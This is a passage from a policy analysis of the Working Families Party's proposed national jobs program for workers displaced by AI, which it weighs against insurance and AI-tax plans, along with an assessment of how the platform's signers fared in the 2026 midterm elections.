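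Insurance is a fairer comparison with a public job, because it replaces most of a wage. A year of benefits at 75% of a $43,000 wage would cost $32,250, while a year in a public job at $25 an hour would cost about $70,000. For the additional $37,750 or so, the public gets a year of the worker's labor, and she gets higher pay and whatever else she values about having a job. The extra spending may well be worthwhile if she looks after children whose parents could not otherwise find care, but it isn't if an official invented the task just to keep her busy.

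Whether cash or a public job is better therefore depends on the worker. Someone with 20 years of experience and a fair chance of finding a similar job would lose time in an unrelated public job. A new graduate has less to lose, and a public job would give her the experience employers ask for, which cash can't provide. If jobs became scarce for everyone, income support would keep people out of poverty and their spending would support some jobs, but public hiring would create more.

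### Whether it is too early

The argument for waiting is that unemployment is low and that a large national program would be a clumsy way to help young people who can't find openings in certain occupations. Kevin Thompson, a financial adviser whom Blake interviewed, said the full economic impact of AI had yet to appear in the data, and he expects it to be good for the job market. A program designed too early could also train people for occupations that AI takes over next.

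The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which favors stronger support for workers, replies in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) that uncertainty does not excuse failing to help workers today. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* makes the stronger argument that a better safety net would help people who lose a job for any reason. On that view, improving unemployment insurance would be worthwhile even if fears about AI proved wrong.

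The objection is strongest against plans that are hard to reverse. Sanders's bill would take half of every large AI company within months, before anyone knew whether mass unemployment was coming. Wyden's 52 weeks and Bores's dividend would cost little unless conditions got much worse. A public jobs program falls in between. Congress could wait to hire people but choose projects and employers in advance, as WPA officials advised.

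### What could be combined

Insurance and public jobs work best together in sequence. A laid-off worker could collect benefits while looking for ordinary work, and the government could offer a public job to anyone still out of work when the benefits ran out. In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland proposed something close to the second step, a bill to fund temporary jobs for the country's 2 million long-term unemployed, according to Brown (2026), in *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*. At $70,000 each, jobs for all of them would cost $140 billion a year. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping job losses would call for more than insurance.

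Money is the main obstacle to combining the larger plans.

| Source of money | Plans that would use it | Could they coexist? |
|---|---|---|
| AI sales or use | Casar's jobs, Bores's dividend, Kelly's fund | Yes, but they would compete for one source of revenue |
| Shares in AI companies | Sanders's fund, OpenAI's fund | Unlikely, since they are two versions of one idea |
| Data centers | Wyden's aid for displaced workers | Yes, with a jobs program or a dividend |
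| Large fortunes | The party's jobs program and its other planks | Partly, since Sanders's tax would shrink some of those fortunes |
| General federal revenue | Training tax credit, PREPARE Act | Yes, with any of the others |

Even plans in different rows would often tax the same companies. A tax on AI sales lowers the profits that give AI shares their value, so Casar's tax would slightly reduce Sanders's dividend. Wyden's and Kelly's bills would both raise benefits to 75% of pay, so Congress would need only one of them for that. If it used Wyden's, Kelly's tax money could go to service jobs instead.

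## The signers, the campaign and the midterm results

By the party's count, seven of the 15 candidates who signed the Guarantee won House seats in November 2026. Five of the seven ran in safe Democratic seats. Democrats of all kinds did well, and several of the party's best results came from candidates who hadn't signed. Ackerman's summary of the party's winning agenda afterward included pausing data centers but not the jobs program.

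### How the pledge is meant to work

The party's leaders told NOTUS they wanted the platform to be a standard for challengers to more moderate Democratic incumbents. A challenger who signs can ask in a primary why her opponent hasn't. If she wins and later votes against the platform, the party can cite her pledge and back someone else next time. Delia Ramirez, who called the planks a "litmus test", also described them as "the basics of what every Democratic candidate should be talking about".

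The threat is strongest in safe seats, where a Democrat who is sure to beat any Republican can lose only to another Democrat. Turnout in primaries is low, so a group with committed volunteers has a lot of influence. In a closely divided district, a bitter primary could weaken the Democratic nominee enough for a Republican to win.

The party also gives candidates practical help. On the eve of the election, Mitchell (2026) told allies in *The Party of the Pissed Off Majority* that the party had spent more than $1 million on digital ads for Randy Villegas in California's Central Valley. It had trained Villegas to run for local office years earlier and advised his congressional campaign on fundraising and the press. In Michigan's Senate race, the party and its allies spent $1.3 million on digital ads for Abdul El-Sayed, while Mitchell put the spending against him at more than $270 million. A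 million dollars can change a House primary but is a tiny share of the spending in a race like Michigan's.

The pledge is loose enough on policy that a member could vote against Greg Casar's jobs bill and still truthfully say she supports a national jobs program.

### The centrist case and the party's reply

Centrist groups object to pledges in general. Notes from Third Way's February 2025 retreat urged Democrats to refuse questionnaires from the far left and avoid forums that impose purity tests. Adam Jentleson, who later founded the Searchlight Institute, argued in The New York Times in November 2024 that Democrats should say no to interest groups more often. Republicans can attack a candidate in the fall for a position that helped in the spring.

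The jobs plank is less vulnerable to this argument than many demands from the left, because creating jobs is popular. Its cost is easier to attack. In the party's own July poll of contested districts, most voters leaned toward candidates who would avoid broad new programs that might raise taxes or deficits.

The New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats, wants to harness "the potential of AI while establishing guardrails that protect workers and consumers". It also wants government and business to work together so that America "outcompetes China", which would be hard to combine with a pause on data centers. Guardrails might include notice before layoffs or limits on monitoring staff, but they wouldn't give displaced workers new jobs.

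Mitchell replied that voters were turning on Trump without fully trusting either major party, so Democrats had to win back working-class voters with an economic program. David Mirtz, the Working Families Party's co-chair in New York City, gave moderates more credit. He wrote in The Chief that they had won by large margins and taken reliably Republican districts, some in the South, and he attributed the victory to both wings.

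Haley Stevens, who lost Michigan's Senate primary to El-Sayed, endorsed his Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, shortly before the election, according to Mitchell. The Working Families Party says El-Sayed won. Mallory McMorrow, who had proposed a jobs program designed around AI, also did not win the nomination.

### From jobs to data centers

Sitting members of Congress did the most to promote the jobs plank, through Casar's bill and calls from Ayanna Pressley and Elizabeth Warren for a job guarantee. Julie Gonzales, the candidate who made the fullest case for the program at the launch, lost her primary ten weeks later.

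William Lawrence, who ran in Michigan's 7th district, around Lansing, had signed the Guarantee, but by Mitchell's account he built his campaign around opposition to AI data centers and corporate greed. Lawrence was a founding member of the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, and the party was one of the first organizations to endorse him.

In a statement after the election, Ackerman listed a pause on data centers alongside the cost of living, corruption, taxes on billionaires and foreign wars, but did not mention the Guarantee.

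Data centers are easier to campaign on than a jobs program. Voters can see the site, worry about their electricity bills and attend the council's vote. Pausing construction needs no new federal tax. Job losses are spread across many workplaces, and it is hard to show which losses AI caused.

But the two policies deal with different problems. A pause wouldn't get a laid-off customer service agent a new job, and her former employer could keep using AI that runs in existing data centers. A pause might slow later job losses by keeping computing power scarce and expensive, unless companies built data centers abroad.

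Some union members would also lose their next job under a pause. Union electricians, ironworkers and pipefitters build many of the data centers, and construction unions have supported projects in several states. Building workers make their living from one temporary project after another, and two years is a long job for them. If a center employed 1,500 of them for two years and 100 permanent staff after that, it would give the building workers substantial work, though its opponents could fairly say it created few lasting jobs.

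Replacing that work with public construction would cost at least $105 million a year, based on $70,000 for a job at $25 an hour, and a union electrician costs more. The party could reduce the conflict by asking Congress to pay for housing, transit and power lines first, so that union hiring halls would have somewhere to send members when work on data centers stopped. The green infrastructure jobs that Gonzales described could serve this purpose, but only if the money came before the pause.

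In the near future, the party may have more influence over data centers than over jobs, because states regulate electric utilities. Ackerman reports that the party's candidates now hold three of the five seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission and were on course to win two of five on Arizona's equivalent. These commissions rule on utilities' plans for new power plants and decide how households and large customers split the cost. They could make data centers pay more of it without waiting for Congress.

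### The eight who didn't win

Two signers lost Democratic primaries. One of them, Gonzales, lost to Senator John Hickenlooper on 30 June (Ingold, 2026, *John Hickenlooper wins Democratic primary for U.S. Senate over Julie Gonzales*). Hickenlooper won in November (Frank, 2026, *Incumbent John Hickenlooper triumphs in U.S. Senate race*).

Antonio Reynoso lost in New York's 7th district to Claire Valdez, a democratic socialist backed by Mayor Zohran Mamdani, according to 710 WOR's *Valdez Wins NY Democratic Primary For 7th Congressional District* (2026). Voters there chose between left-wing candidates, and the party now counts Valdez among its new members.

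Elizabeth Kirtley, not Adrian Vitus, won the Democratic primary in Ohio's 6th district, according to Morning Journal's *Rulli far outdistances Dem opponent in funding for Congress race* (2026). In November she lost to the Republican incumbent, Michael Rulli, by 60% to 40%, according to the unofficial count in The Vindicator's *Rulli, Joyce win reelection bids* (2026).

Graham Platner won the Senate primary in Maine but left the race on 10 July, after a former partner accused him of rape. He denies the allegations (Miller, *Graham Platner makes it official in Maine*, 2026). Maine Democrats replaced him with Troy Jackson, a logger and former state legislator (ABC News, *Troy Jackson secures Democratic nomination for Maine Senate race*, 2026). The Working Families Party lists Jackson as a new senator, but he isn't on its May list of signers, so Maine doesn't count as a win for a signer.

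The other four lost in November. In California the top two primary candidates advance regardless of party, and two signers faced fellow Democrats. One of them, Mai Vang, pulled ahead of Representative Doris Matsui in the June primary count (Rodriguez, 2026, *Vang pulls ahead of incumbent Matsui in Congressional District 7 primary race*) but lost to her in the fall. Vang, 41, had argued for generational change against Matsui, 82 (Associated Press, 2026, *Democrat Doris Matsui wins reelection to U.S. House*), so her loss is weak evidence about the Guarantee.

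Connie Chan, one of the signers, lost the race for Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat to Scott Wiener, a state senator known for writing California's AI safety law. CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) notes that Pelosi, one of the most powerful Democrats of recent decades, had endorsed Chan.

Amanda Hollowell narrowly lost to Jim Kingston in a coastal Georgia district that AJC's *U.S. House District 1* (2026) described as solidly Republican. Kingston won about 51.4% of the vote, according to Vimalanathan and Harwell's *Jim Kingston defeats Hollowell in tight Coastal Georgia election* (2026). Charles Booker lost the Kentucky Senate race to Andy Barr, who will take Mitch McConnell's seat, according to Schramm's *Republican Andy Barr to fill Sen. Mitch McConnell’s seat* (2026).

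| Type of seat | Signers who won | Signers who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or strongly Democratic | Gonzales-Torres, Lander, McKinney, Rabb, White | Chan, Gonzales, Reynoso, Vang |
| Competitive | Lawrence, Villegas | Platner |
| Strongly Republican | None | Booker, Hollowell, Vitus |

Villegas is only provisionally a winner. Ackerman listed him among the new members on 6 November but wrote in the same statement that he "leads", and California takes weeks to count its mail ballots.

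### Checking the party's list

The party claimed "at least" 16 new House members and two new senators, and it named all 18. But Analilia Mejia of New Jersey was already in Congress when she signed the Guarantee, and Robert White will be the District of Columbia's nonvoting delegate. That leaves 14 new voting members of the House, if Villegas kept his lead.

News reports confirm some of the others. *Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York* (Campbell, 2026) reported victories for Valdez, Brad Lander and Darializa Avila Chevalier. *Poindexter declared winner in Ohio's hotly contested 7th District race* (Jackson, 2026) reported that the Associated Press had called Ohio's 7th district for Brian Poindexter over the Republican incumbent, Max Miller. Cait Conley's race in the Hudson Valley was undecided on election night because of voting machine problems, and the party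 counted her as a winner three days later.

Only eight of the 18 people on the list had signed the Guarantee by May. The seven candidates and Mejia had signed, but neither senator had.

The party also said it had won "every general election battleground race". Whether that is true depends on which races count as battlegrounds. Mitchell's memo had named seven candidates to watch, four in closely divided seats and three in more Republican ones. The party won the four closely divided seats, again if Villegas won, but two of the other three candidates, Angie Nixon in Florida's Senate race and Justin Pearson in Tennessee, aren't on the list of winners. Ackerman wrote that Nixon came within three points.

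### Whether the platform helped

Winning a safe seat in November is no evidence that the platform appeals to voters. Campbell called the results for Lander, Valdez and Avila Chevalier a foregone conclusion because their districts are so Democratic, and the real contests there were the primaries. Mitchell counted seven primary victories in safe seats, three of them over incumbents, which shows that the party can win among Democratic voters. But signers didn't reliably win even among those voters, since four of the nine in strongly Democratic seats lost to other Democrats.

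Competitive House seats are a better test, but only two signers ran in them. Republicans won Lawrence's district by about four points in 2024 and Villegas's by about seven, and California has since redrawn Villegas's district to help the Democrats. Both candidates also ran in an excellent year for their party. If Democrats everywhere improved their margins by eight points, a candidate who won by four points where the party had lost by four did no better than average.

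In a broad swing, Democrats made a net gain of at least seven Senate seats, going from 47 to at least 54. At least six of those gains came from Democrats who aren't on the Working Families Party's list. Of the two senators on the list, only Jackson took a seat from a Republican, because a Democrat already held the Michigan seat.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, a moderate, also improved on her last result, winning by 20 points after winning by six in 2022. She had the Working Families Party's ballot line both times, so its endorsement can't easily explain the improvement.

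Poindexter's result is the best evidence for the party's kind of politics. By Ackerman's figures, he won by 10 points in a district that Trump had carried by 11. That 21-point change is larger than Hochul's 14, though it compares a House race with a presidential one. Ackerman also wrote that Bob Brooks, a firefighter and union leader, won Pennsylvania's 7th district by a larger margin than any other swing-district candidate in the state.

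But neither man was on the May list of signers. Their victories support the case for populist candidates more than the case for this platform, and their backgrounds may have helped as much as their policies. Before the election, Potts (2026) asked in *These Candidates Don't Talk to Working People—They Are Working People* whether union members running as Democrats could win and make the party do more for labor. Hollowell's narrow loss in Georgia is the most encouraging result for a signer in a Republican district. Kirtley's 20-point loss in Ohio shows that the swing didn't make every such seat close.

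A proper test would compare signers' gains since 2024 with those of other Democrats in districts with similar voters. With only two signers in competitive House seats, one unusually good candidate or weak opponent could determine the outcome of that test. The results do show that a Democrat could sign the Guarantee and still win a competitive seat, something centrists feared pledges would prevent.

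### The new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, is in line to become speaker and would have the most influence over which bills reach a vote. If every sitting signer returns, the new Congress will have 25 signers, three in the Senate and 22 in the House. They would have enough votes to put pressure on the leadership, but far too few to pass a bill alone.

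Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so with 54 seats the Democrats would need six Republicans. A budget procedure called reconciliation allows tax and spending measures to pass with a simple majority. Casar's AI tax and the grants it would fund might qualify, but rules about union bargaining probably wouldn't, because the procedure excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is only incidental. Democrats could therefore fund the jobs without passing the rules that would help make them union jobs.

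President Trump could veto a reconciliation bill like any other. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate, 13 more than the Democrats' 54, and about 290 in the House. A large jobs program is unlikely to become law before his term ends in January 2029 unless he signs it. A small pilot has a better chance, because Congress could attach it to a spending bill that he wants for other reasons.

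States may be able to act sooner on the union part of the plank. Ackerman wrote that the party's candidates had helped Democrats win full control of state government in Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Georgia allows few public employees to bargain collectively. If a state like Georgia changed its law, a later federal program of grants to local governments could create union jobs there.

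A House majority can also hold hearings and put members on record. A vote on Casar's bill would make the litmus test more precise by showing which Democrats support a particular program with a particular tax. But the bill will lapse in January with the other jobs proposals, and the sponsors don't appear to have announced when they will reintroduce them. The New Jersey pilot will also need a new lead sponsor in the House, because Bonnie Watson Coleman is retiring. Adam Hamawy, who won her seat, is on the party's list of new members. Democrats have named a labor bill, the PRO Act, as a priority for the new Congress but have made no similar promise about a jobs program.
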